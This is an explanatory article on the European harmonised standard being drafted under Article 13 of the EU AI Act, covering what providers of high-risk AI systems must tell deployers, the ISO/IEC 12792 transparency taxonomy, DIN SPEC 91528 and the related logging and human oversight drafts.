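# The European standard on transparency and information for deployers of high-risk AI systems

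## What Article 13 requires and why a standard was requested (2021 to 2024)

The European standard on transparency and information for deployers of high-risk AI systems will set out what the makers of such systems have to tell the organisations that use them. This duty comes from Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are turning the duty into requirements that an assessor can check. Working Group 4 (WG 4) of their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing the standard. In December 2026 it is still a draft, and drafts of European standards have the prefix "prEN" before their number. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for having the AI Act standards available. Following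 the standard brings no special legal status until it is final and the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The drafts are largely confidential, so the law and the Commission's requests are the firmest public evidence of what the standard has to contain.

The Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Article 3 defines both terms, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* and Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* reproduce the definitions within the articles that use them. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, or if it is a product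 regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The instructions for use are the information a provider gives deployers, in particular about a system's intended purpose and proper use.

When an employer uses a software company's tool to rank job applications, the company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the applicant is neither. Article 13 governs what the company tells the employer. Article 50 also concerns transparency, but it is about informing the public. According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), Article 50 should help people recognise when they are dealing with AI or AI-made content.

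### Article 13, clause by clause

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, current to 27 July 2026, has three paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and build a high-risk system that works in a "sufficiently transparent" way for deployers to understand what its output means and make proper use of it. On this wording, a well-written manual for an opaque system would probably not be enough. Under the next sentence, the type and degree of transparency must be appropriate for the provider and the deployer to meet their own obligations under the Act. WG 4 can therefore assess transparency by whether a deployer, such as an employer, could carry out its duties under the Act with the tool and instructions it has been given. It does not need to settle how transparent a system is in general.

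Paragraph 2 requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use, "in an appropriate digital format or otherwise". The information in them must be concise, complete, correct and clear, as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. These requirements can conflict. Instructions that included every test result would be complete but not concise. An assessor can check whether a statement is correct by comparing it with the provider's test records, but whether it is comprehensible depends on the reader. A hospital with its own data scientists might understand instructions that a firm with ten employees might not. Paragraph 2 sets no threshold for any of the seven qualities, which is perhaps the clearest reason for wanting a standard.

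Paragraph 3 lists what the instructions must contain "at least". Many of the items carry a qualifier, which leaves room for choices in the standard.

| Point | What the instructions must contain | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Identity and contact details of the provider and of its authorised representative | "where applicable", for the representative |
| (b)(i) | The intended purpose | none |
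| (b)(ii) | The tested and expected level of accuracy (with its metrics), robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect it | "known and foreseeable", for the circumstances |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances of intended use or of misuse that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | "known or foreseeable"; misuse only if "reasonably foreseeable" |
| (b)(iv) | The system's technical capabilities for giving information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" |
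| (b)(v) | Performance for specific persons or groups among the system's intended subjects | "when appropriate" |
| (b)(vi) | Specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data | "when appropriate"; "taking into account the intended purpose" |
| (b)(vii) | Information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "where applicable" |
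| (c) | Changes to the system and its performance that the provider fixed in advance, at the initial conformity assessment | "if any" |
| (d) | Human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical aids to interpreting the output | none |
| (e) | Computing and hardware needs, expected lifetime, and maintenance with its frequency, including software updates | "any necessary", for maintenance |
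| (f) | Mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the logs | "where relevant" |

In the instructions for the hiring tool, the provider might state that the tool ranks applications for office jobs and that its rankings match experienced recruiters' judgments in a given share of cases, but less often when applicants send scanned documents. The provider might also warn that employers who reject the lower-ranked half of applications without reading them risk discriminating against some applicants.

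Whether "where applicable" or "if any" applies is mostly a question of fact, such as whether the tool has a function for explaining its rankings. "When appropriate" requires a judgement, and it qualifies the items on performance for particular groups and on data, both of which an employer worried about discrimination would want to see. Article 13 sets no test for what is appropriate and does not require the provider to tell the deployer that it has left something out. The item on data also lists its contents as alternatives, joined by "or", so a provider could plausibly supply specifications for the input data and nothing about the training data.

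Article 13 requires providers to disclose "known and foreseeable" circumstances that may affect accuracy, but "known or foreseeable" circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Read literally, this means a provider must warn of a foreseeable danger even if it did not know about it, but need not mention a foreseeable cause of lower accuracy that it did not know about. Nothing in the article indicates that legislators meant to create this gap, and WG 4 could close it in practice by treating both alike. The group's choice matters because a duty limited to known weaknesses would reward providers who test little.

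Point (b)(vii) is also odd because it requires information for interpreting the output only "where applicable", even though paragraph 1 makes interpretation the aim of the whole article. The qualifier may have little effect, since it is hard to think of a high-risk system whose deployer needs no help reading the output.

The reasons for Article 13 are given in Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Its opening lines, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya prints beside the article, refer to the "opacity and complexity of certain AI systems" and the need to help deployers fulfil their obligations. Under the recital, a system must be transparent before it is placed on the market or put into service.

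The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) describes the requirement in the Commission's April 2021 proposal as "transparency and provision of information to users". The final Act replaced "users" with "deployers". A deployer is the person or organisation with authority over the system's use, whereas "user" in ordinary speech could mean anyone who interacts with the system.

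### What deployers must do with the instructions

Under Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system in accordance with the provider's instructions, and must monitor its operation on the basis of those instructions. Deployers therefore have a legal duty to respect any restriction the provider includes, but no particular reason to watch for a weakness the provider leaves out.

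Several other duties in Article 26 lean on single items in the Article 13 list:

- Deployers must assign human oversight to competent people. They may organise the work as they like, but the measures are the ones that the provider has indicated, and they learn of these from point (d).
- Deployers who control the input data must make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This is difficult without the specifications in point (b)(vi), which the provider owes only "when appropriate".
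- Deployers must keep the logs (the records of events that the system makes automatically) for at least six months, as far as they control them. Point (f) covers the mechanisms for this.
- Where data protection law demands an impact assessment, deployers must use the Article 13 information to carry it out.

Under the Act, a deployer with reason to think that using a system according to its instructions may create a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and must suspend use. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Financial institutions that comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law are treated as meeting the Act's monitoring obligation.

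Deployers do not normally receive the technical documentation, the fuller file that providers must compile under Article 11 and Annex IV. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates the purpose of this file. It must demonstrate that the system complies with the Act and give national authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that carry out independent conformity assessments) the information they need to check this. The instructions need only enable deployers to use the system properly. The amending law lets smaller companies supply the technical documentation on a simplified form, but it did not change Article 13, so they get no similar simplification for the instructions.

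A company that takes over the provider's role under Article 25, for instance by turning someone else's system into a high-risk one, is entitled to more information and technical access than a deployer. The initial provider must give it sufficient technical documentation and targeted technical access, and must inform it about "known limitations and failure modes". The initial provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Article 13 requires information on "limitations of performance" but does not mention failure modes, and the Act does not specify whether the transparency standard should cover them.

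### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests in support of an EU law. The arrangement dates from 1985. It limits legislation to "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to standards, according to a document in European Ombudsman case 2025/1974/MIK.

The process starts with a formal request, which CEN and CENELEC may accept or decline. Experts who joined through their national standards bodies then write the draft. According to the European Commission, its officials attend the meetings as counsellors and observers but do not help draft the text. The draft then goes to Enquiry, where national standards bodies gather public comments and vote, and normally to a second ballot called the Formal Vote. Under the exceptional measures of October 2025, CEN-CENELEC will skip the Formal Vote on these AI standards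 if the Enquiry result is positive, and will address the comments in the next version. The text that enters Enquiry may therefore be very close to the one providers end up following, even if it attracts objections.

After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews its substance. If it finds that the standard accurately reflects the law, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts only with that citation. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements, unless they can prove otherwise. The standard is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance by other means, but with less certainty about the result.

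The presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). If WG 4 left hardware needs out of the standard, for example, providers would have to show for themselves that they met that requirement.

The request now in force, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), requires each standard to include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any relevant requirements it does not cover. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot count as covering the legal requirements addressed by that other standard. So it seems that WG 4 could not satisfy Article 13 just by referring to ISO/IEC 12792, the international taxonomy of information about AI systems.

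Certain product laws let a manufacturer avoid a third-party assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3) as amended in 2026, the maker of a product with high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these are available, covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements include Article 13, so a gap in the transparency standard alone could make a third-party assessment necessary.

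### The requests and the postponed dates

The European Commission drafted its request for standards in December 2022, before the Act was adopted. It wanted the technical groundwork to be ready when the Act began to apply, and argued that standards could put developers, especially small ones, on an equal footing. The fourth of the draft's ten subjects was "transparency and information provisions to the users of AI systems", with a deadline of 31 January 2025.

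The adopted version, the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), followed five months later. A law firm's summary, CMS's *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, paraphrases the request's transparency item as specifications for design solutions "enabling users to understand the system's output and use it appropriately". The item also covered instructions for use, including the system's capabilities, limitations and maintenance. The deadline was by then 30 April 2025, which CMS thought might be difficult to meet because most standards take three to four years.

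In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to the Commission. Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported for the news outlet Euronews that they now expected to finish in 2026. The Commission replaced its request on 23 June 2025 to reset the timetable and match the final Act. The new text on transparency is brief and requires the specifications to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 13". Those elements include the items with qualifiers, so WG 4 presumably has to deal with group performance and data, even though a given provider may sometimes have grounds to leave them out. The heading of this passage uses the Act's word "deployers", while the list of standards in the same decision still uses "users".

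Two general conditions in the European Commission's decision are also relevant to Article 13. Standards must include, where applicable, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance, which is difficult for a term like "comprehensible". They must also take account of the state of the art, which the decision defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. WG 4 therefore probably need not require the newest techniques for explaining outputs.

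Article 1 of the decision sets the new deadline at 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the decision was adopted, though some accounts give August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In October 2025 they moved the target to the fourth quarter of 2026 and set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which they did not list in the announcement. The request expires on 28 February 2027, which leaves little time for further delay.

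The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, citing delays in standards, guidance and the establishment of national authorities. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Both dates apply even if the transparency standard is not ready.

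Some deployers will wait longer for Article 13 instructions, or may never get them. If a provider lawfully put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For regulated products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where equivalent rules in product law may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act.

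## The international transparency taxonomy and its adoption in Europe (2023 to 2025)

WG 4 could build on a document about AI transparency that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) were already writing for worldwide use. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard in November 2025. The document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), is usually called ISO/IEC 12792. It catalogues the information that organisations can disclose about an AI system. Each entry, called an information element, is one defined item, such as the system's intended purpose, and the text explains what the element means and why it might matter to different stakeholders. The catalogue applies to any organisation and any AI system, high-risk or not. ISO charges 181 Swiss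 francs for the 45-page document, but the contents list and opening clauses are free.

### Levels and stakeholders

ISO/IEC 12792 sorts its elements into four levels:

- The context level covers the system's relation to society and the environment, including labour practices and consumer needs. For the hiring tool, this might include its effect on recruiters' jobs.
- The system level covers the product as the customer receives it: its uses and limitations, inputs and outputs, logging and performance.
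- The model level covers the inner workings, such as the algorithm, the computing hardware and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training).
- The dataset level covers the origin, properties, biases and preparation of data. It has its own clause because developers can reuse one dataset in several systems.

A separate clause covers who needs the information, and ISO/IEC's examples are a customer deciding whether a system suits its situation and an auditor checking whether the system complies with requirements. Neither exactly matches the Act's deployer. The ISO vocabulary uses "AI customer" and "AI user" instead, so WG 4 could not copy these roles into a European standard without first deciding how they relate to the Act's terms. An employer using the hiring tool is probably both a customer and a user.

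### Some elements in detail

"Functional limitations" is the element that matters most to a deployer worried about failures. It belongs to a group on the system's applicability, together with intended purposes, capabilities, recommended uses and precluded uses. All five start on page 22, as does the next group, so each entry can have only a few lines. That leaves little room for rules on how a provider should look for limitations or how precisely it should state them. The context level, by comparison, takes up eight pages.

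The taxonomy separates limitations from precluded uses. The hiring tool's lower accuracy in ranking scanned documents is a limitation, while rejecting applicants on the ranking alone, which deployers are instructed not to do, is a precluded use. Article 13 has no separate item for precluded uses, although listing them would help a provider describe the intended purpose and the risks of misuse.

Recommended and precluded uses also illustrate the taxonomy's modular design. A company might build the hiring tool on an open-source general-purpose model whose developer has documented its inner workings and its recommended and precluded uses. The company can then refer to that documentation, describe any model it has developed itself, and write its own list of uses for the whole tool. It can discard the developer's list if it considers it irrelevant to the tool. A warning against using the model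 to assess people would clearly stay relevant, but the clause provides no check on the company's judgement.

At the dataset level, "Data provenance" can include who funded a dataset. The provider may be unable to state this if volunteers created the dataset or a contract prevents disclosure. Under "Comparison with alternative systems", the provider can report how its system performs against similar ones, unless it is a new type of system. Article 13 requires neither, but an employer choosing between two hiring tools might find the comparison more useful than much of what the Act requires.

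### From proposal to European standard

According to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, the international project began on 15 February 2022, ten months before the Commission drafted its first request for standards. The project belonged to SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. The original proposal, which the British standards body BSI opened for comment, aimed partly to provide a basis for "technology-specific, industry-specific or region-specific standards". It also suggested annexes with a "form" for each kind of stakeholder, containing only the elements that stakeholder needed. It drew on company documents such as Google's Model Cards and IBM's FactSheets. A form for deployers would have come close to a template for Article 13, but the published standard has one page of example templates instead of these forms.

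The European project began on 22 September 2023, according to the German standards body DIN. WG 4 was responsible on the European side and SC 42's working group on trustworthiness on the international side. ISO and CEN processed the drafts in parallel under the Vienna Agreement, which governs their cooperation. Voting on the ISO/IEC draft ran from 23 April to 16 July 2024, and voting on the final draft ran from 2 June to 28 July 2025. CEN approved the text on 29 August 2025. ISO/IEC published the international edition on 11 November 2025, and the European edition, EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025, followed a week later with the text adopted "without any modification". The standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-members of the EU such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom, had until May 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

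Between the 2024 draft and the published text, the guidance changed more than the list of elements. The constraints on disclosure and the "transparency objectives and goals" each gained their own heading, though the material on constraints may not be new, since the clause after it starts on page 6 in both versions. Examples of stakeholder roles replaced an annex on language data, and the dataset clause gained subsections on language and vision data. The five applicability elements kept their headings. ISO/IEC's redline, which marks edits between July 2024 and May 2025, shows mostly small corrections in the foreword and introduction. The main addition there is a credit to JTC 21 for its collaboration, so European experts had a formal part in the text, even though they did not write it for the AI Act.

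### How the elements compare with Article 13(3)

The headings of ISO/IEC 12792 suggest the following correspondence with the contents that Article 13(3) requires for instructions for use.

| Article 13(3) | Closest headings in ISO/IEC 12792 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Provider's identity | Basic information (8.2) | Probably none |
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Intended purposes, recommended uses, precluded uses (8.4) | Taxonomy is broader |
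| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Functional limitations (8.4.4); quality and performance (8.7); functional correctness (9.6) | No heading for robustness or cybersecurity |
| (b)(iii) Circumstances that may lead to risks | Societal context (7.2); risk management (8.3.4); precluded uses (8.4.6) | No heading for foreseeable misuse or for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
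| (b)(iv) and (vii) Explaining and interpreting output | Expected inputs and outputs (8.5.2); access to internal elements (8.6) | No heading for explanations |
| (b)(v) Performance for specific groups | Quality and performance (8.7); data biases and limitations (10.6) | No heading for performance by group |
| (b)(vi) Input, training and test data | Expected inputs and outputs (8.5.2); data used (9.5); all of clause 10 | Taxonomy is much broader |
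| (c) Changes fixed in advance | Configuration management (8.5.9); models in evolutive systems (9.4.9) | Partial overlap |
| (d) Human oversight | Human factors (8.5.7) | No heading for oversight measures |
| (e) Computing needs, lifetime, maintenance | Compute hardware (9.4.7); computational costs (9.4.8) | No heading for lifetime or system maintenance |
| (f) Logs | Logging and storing (8.5.4) | Same subject |

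An element may cover more than its heading indicates. Robustness tests, for example, could come under "verification and validation processes". Still, the match looks strongest for information about the product and its data, and weaker for information that helps a deployer recognise risks, interpret outputs and oversee the system, as its own duties require. "Risk management" is among the organisational processes, so it probably concerns how the provider manages risk in general, whereas an employer needs to know which situations are risky when it uses this particular tool.

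ISO/IEC 12792 has a notable gap on explanation. It defines transparency as relevant stakeholders receiving appropriate information about a system. A provider could achieve this with documents alone, without the interpretable design that Article 13 requires. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes "Explanation Cards" for algorithms that explain outputs, and argues that the cards could help providers comply with Article 13.

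The taxonomy also includes many items that Article 13 does not require, such as environmental disclosures, hyperparameters and access to source code. Much of the model-level detail would fit better in the technical documentation than in the instructions for use.

### Why the taxonomy gives no presumption of conformity

The "EN" in the European edition's name means only that CEN and CENELEC have adopted the standard. To support a presumption of conformity with Article 13, a standard would need requirements that an assessor could check, but ISO/IEC 12792 leaves the main decisions to the organisation using it.

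In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "can" a possibility. The European foreword uses "shall" for what national standards bodies must do with the text, while the clauses on applying the taxonomy use "can". For a given AI system, all four levels "can be considered", and the elements are useful "in at least some cases". Clause 5.3 gives reasons for leaving elements out. For example, source code may be proprietary, and revealing how much data labellers earned may conflict with their privacy. An organisation can also weigh the costs and benefits of each element and define the level of transparency it needs.

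A provider of a hiring tool could therefore decide that the burden of publishing the tool's error rate for scanned documents outweighed the benefit. It could plausibly argue that it had followed clause 5.3, but it would still breach Article 13 if the error rate was one of the mandatory items. Even a "shall" within an individual entry would probably govern only how to describe an item, since clause 5.3 leaves the choice of items open. The taxonomy also sets no general rule on which items a provider must give to deployers in particular, or in how much detail.

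The published text also lacks the annex that would link its clauses to the AI Act. Its only two annexes cover templates and stakeholder roles. JTC 21's draft on quality management, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), has an Annex ZA that covers its relationship with the Act. The draft's scope is to specify requirements, and its foreword states that the committee prepared it under a Commission request. The foreword of EN ISO/IEC 12792 mentions no such request.

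*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, says that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot be used for presumption of conformity. The JRC also warned against too many requirements, especially abstract ones, so making every element of the taxonomy mandatory would be a poor way to solve this problem.

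### International or European text

The JRC's broader complaint is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. This is a serious objection to adopting international standards on risk management, but a weaker one to adopting ISO/IEC 12792, which focuses mainly on the AI system and has entries on workers and consumers. The JRC thought the taxonomy could be a "solid foundation" if the published version covered everything the Act required, including risks to individuals and society. WG 4 could then concentrate on concrete requirements, including the scope and structure of the documents that providers must produce. Judging by its headings, the taxonomy covers only part of what the Act requires.

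There are still good practical reasons to use the taxonomy. A company that sells a hiring tool inside and outside Europe could collect most of the information once, under one set of headings, and then add what the AI Act requires. Its suppliers could do the same, which matters when one company's model is used in another company's product. European experts would also avoid spending months on definitions that SC 42 has already agreed.

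Speed is a weaker argument. SC 42 took almost four years to produce a catalogue that lets organisations choose what to disclose. A mandatory list would presumably have taken longer, because SC 42's members come from countries with different laws, and the result would probably not have matched Article 13.

A note in the quality management draft lists three options for European standards bodies: write a new standard, adopt an international one or adapt it. For transparency, WG 4 has adopted the taxonomy and is also writing its own standard, prEN 18229-2. The abstract of this draft, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2: Transparency*, lists "requirements" alongside terminology and guidance. This division of labour seems sensible and matches the plan for regional standards in the original ISO/IEC proposal. Some duplication remains, because WG 4 apparently cannot just refer to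 the taxonomy and has to write out the mandatory content itself. If it changes the definitions in the process, providers will have to work with two meanings of a term like "limitation".

### The German alternative

In August 2026, DIN published another method for getting from categories to requirements. *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (DIN SPEC 91528; Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena et al., 2026) shows how to work out what a particular law or system requires. It is free, in English and 78 pages long. A project workshop wrote the text under DIN's PAS procedure, and DIN published it less than two years after the business plan was adopted (DIN, 2024).

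The method starts with eight guiding questions: what the content is, why someone needs it, what impact it has, who provides it, who receives it, how, at what stage of the system's life, and in which context. Each question comes with a list of categories, much as ISO/IEC 12792 has a list of elements. The DIN document describes several ways to use the questions, including collecting all the transparency requirements of one regulation and applying them to a specific AI system. One worked example covers the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and uses the items of Article 13 as answers to the question about content.

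For the hiring tool, a provider might start with the item on performance for specific groups. The employer would receive this information because it has to watch for discrimination. The provider might conclude that it should put a table of results by age and sex in the instructions before the first use, and replace it after each update that changes the rankings. The provider could take the vocabulary for the table from ISO/IEC 12792, but the standard would not help it determine who should receive the table or when.

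DIN SPEC 91528 also includes examples on a skin diagnosis app, supply decisions and robots that work alongside people. The robot example has a standardised "AI system card" and a second card specific to the application. These cards resemble the forms that the ISO/IEC proposal suggested and the published taxonomy largely left out.

The method still depends on the provider's answers. Two providers of similar hiring tools could answer the same eight questions and disagree on whether group results are "appropriate" to disclose, or on how large a difference between groups warrants a warning. DIN SPEC 91528 is a national specification, so it cannot legally settle that disagreement, and following it gives neither provider a presumption of conformity.

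## From one draft to three: logging, transparency and human oversight (2024 to 2026)

WG 4's standard, unlike the DIN method, could bring a presumption of conformity. It began as a CEN/CENELEC project that DIN registered in April 2024. That project was a general framework for trustworthy AI, with "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, sectors or applications. Transparency has since moved between documents twice. The number prEN 18229-2 was used for a different subject until spring 2026, so earlier articles that mention "18229-2" are probably not about transparency.

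### How transparency got its own document

By May 2025 WG 4 had two documents. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the catalogue of the Serbian standards body ISS (2025). Part 2, which CEN/CENELEC had just started, covered accuracy and robustness.

This arrangement lasted into 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's newsletter on JTC 21's work, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), gave 23 January 2026 as the expected start of Enquiry for Part 1 and 11 February for Part 2. WG 4 dealt with the last objections to Part 1 on 7 and 9 January and then sent the text to the Commission, according to the newsletter's next edition (2026). The three-subject version never went to Enquiry. On 11 March the Serbian catalogue registered a new Part 3 from CEN/CENELEC, covering both transparency and human oversight. The three parts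 had their present titles by July, when Luxembourg's standards authorities issued Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

| Date | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | General trustworthiness framework | none | none |
| May 2025 to February 2026 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Accuracy and robustness | none |
| March 2026 | Probably logging only | Probably accuracy and robustness | Transparency and human oversight |
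| July 2026 | Logging | Transparency | Human oversight |

CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have publicly explained the split. The working papers are confidential, although the European Ombudsman called for openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The timing suggests two explanations. In November 2025 Commission officials told JTC 21 that they would assess every requested standard before its Enquiry, so they may have asked for changes to the combined draft that were easier to make in separate documents. WG 4 also had a tactical reason to divide the text. Under the October 2025 measures, a standard can skip its final vote only if the Enquiry vote is positive, and in a combined document objections to the human oversight clauses could have delayed the logging clauses as well.

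It is unclear where the text on accuracy and robustness went. Part 2 kept the internal project number of the old accuracy draft, and DIN's catalogue still shows CEN/CENELEC's old title above the new abstract on transparency. Luxembourg's July list of JTC 21's major projects contains no general standard on accuracy and robustness, only narrower ones, such as evaluation methods for computer vision. This also affects transparency, because Article 13 requires providers to state the accuracy they have tested. An employer cannot easily compare the figures for two hiring tools if their makers measured accuracy differently.

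### Where the three parts stand

Part 1, on logging, was the first to go to Enquiry. CEN/CENELEC submitted it on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date in the catalogue. The same catalogue entry gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027, three months after the Commission's request expires. No voting result is public.

DIN published CEN/CENELEC's draft of Part 3, which covers human oversight, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The result of that Enquiry is not public either.

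The transparency draft is the last of the three. DIN lists a German edition of CEN/CENELEC's Part 2, in English, dated January 2027. DIN dated Part 3 September 2026 but published it in early August, so the transparency draft will probably come out for comment around the end of 2026. On 3 November the German engineering association VDE still described it as a draft in *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). The public catalogues do not list CEN's own Enquiry dates, but a vote is very unlikely to have finished by early December.

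CEN/CENELEC's published scope for Part 2 is two sentences long and, apart from the subject, is worded the same as the scopes for logging and human oversight. Part 2 is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. There appears to be no public contents list or preview, so nobody outside the process can tell how Part 2 handles the qualifiers in Article 13 or what it requires on limitations. The other two parts give some indirect evidence, because both contain a clause on instructions for use.

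### What the logging draft requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26.

The opening pages of CEN/CENELEC's logging draft are public, up to the first row of a table on traceability. They require the provider to design logging for four purposes:

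- identifying situations in which the system could present a risk, or could undergo a "substantial modification" (a change that the provider did not plan at the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose)
- supporting post-market monitoring, the checks that continue once the system is in use
- helping deployers monitor the system's operation
- meeting special requirements for remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist

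An "event" is any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. If the hiring tool fails to rank an application it has received, that failure is an event. The draft's examples come mostly from industrial equipment, such as temperature readings, switches, processor load and network bandwidth. They also include changes in accuracy and data quality, which matter more to an employer. None of the examples is an individual output, such as one applicant's ranking, but the definition is broad enough to cover it.

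The draft defines traceability in general as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. A note narrows this for Article 12. A competent authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct from the logs enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The note does not mention the deployer, even though helping deployers is one of the four purposes. The requirement is also fairly easy to meet. Logs could satisfy it by showing that the approved version of the hiring tool was ranking applications for office jobs, as intended, even if they gave the employer no indication of why a particular applicant came last.

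How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could cause. The provider first determines a level appropriate to the intended purpose, then checks the hazardous situations it has identified against a table of characteristics that trigger additional requirements. A hazardous situation is one that exposes people, property or the environment to a source of harm. Under the first row of the table, if any of the harm is irreversible, the provider must make sure that logs last until the harm can be identified and attributed. The remaining rows are not public.

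Only the headings are available for the two clauses closest to Article 13, clause 5.5.6 on events that support the deployer in monitoring the system and clause 6.2 on instructions for use. Judging by the page numbers, both are short. Clause 5.5.6 shares a page with the start of the clause on biometric identification, which runs over three pages and has separate subclauses on the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review matches. The biometric clause follows a detailed list in Article 12, whereas the Act gives no list of events for ordinary deployers.

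Article 13(3)(f) is supposed to make the logs usable. Suppose the hiring tool records a reading quality of 0.41 for a scanned application. The entry is useless to an employer who does not know it exists, cannot export it, or does not know that the rankings become unreliable below 0.6. The instructions therefore need to list what the tool records and explain how to collect the records and what the values mean. VDE's summary of Article 13 shortens the item to "system logging mechanisms", and a provider working from it might explain how the tool creates logs but not how to read them.

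### A harm that comes to light after 14 months

The retention rule matters most when harm appears late. Suppose a hospital uses a high-risk system to sort chest scans by urgency. In January 2029 the system marks a patient's scan as routine. In March 2030, 14 months later, doctors find a cancer that was visible on the scan and has since become untreatable.

If the hospital keeps its logs for only six months, it deletes the relevant entries in July 2029, eight months before anyone has a reason to look for them. Investigators may be unable to determine which version of the system was running, whether the image was too poor to assess, or whether staff overlooked a warning from the system. The Act may not permit this deletion, because the retention period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose. But six months is the only number in the rule, and a hospital that wants to save storage or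 hold less personal data could easily treat it as the norm.

Under the draft standard, six months would be too short. The harm is irreversible, so the logs from January 2029 would still have to exist in March 2030 and remain available until investigators could attribute the harm. Nobody can know in advance which scans' logs will be needed, so in practice the provider would have to set one period for all of them, presumably based on medical evidence of how long a missed cancer takes to become apparent. The public wording sets no upper limit and leaves open whether the period should cover the usual delay or the longest plausible one, a difference that could amount to many years of records.

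The draft is written primarily for providers, but the hospital may be the one that holds the logs. A retention period in the standard would probably reach the hospital only through the instructions for use. Article 13(3)(f) does not mention how long to store logs, but instructions that omit this would be of little help here. The hospital has a strong reason to comply with a period given in the instructions, because it has a duty to use the system according to them. If the provider gives no period, the hospital has to choose an appropriate one itself, knowing much less than the provider about how the system fails.

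Longer retention also has a drawback for patients, whose data may stay in the logs for years. The draft has a subclause on log protection and privacy and defines de-identification as removing the link between a person and the identifying details. De-identification could conflict with the retention rule, because a log that no longer points to a particular patient may be no use in attributing that patient's harm.

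The hiring tool is a harder case. "Harm" in the draft includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person is aware of it, so an applicant rejected because of her age has suffered harm even if she never finds out. But the draft does not define "irreversible". A provider might keep the logs for years, reasoning that the job has gone to someone else for good, or for only six months, reasoning that compensation can put things right.

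### The standards behind the logging draft

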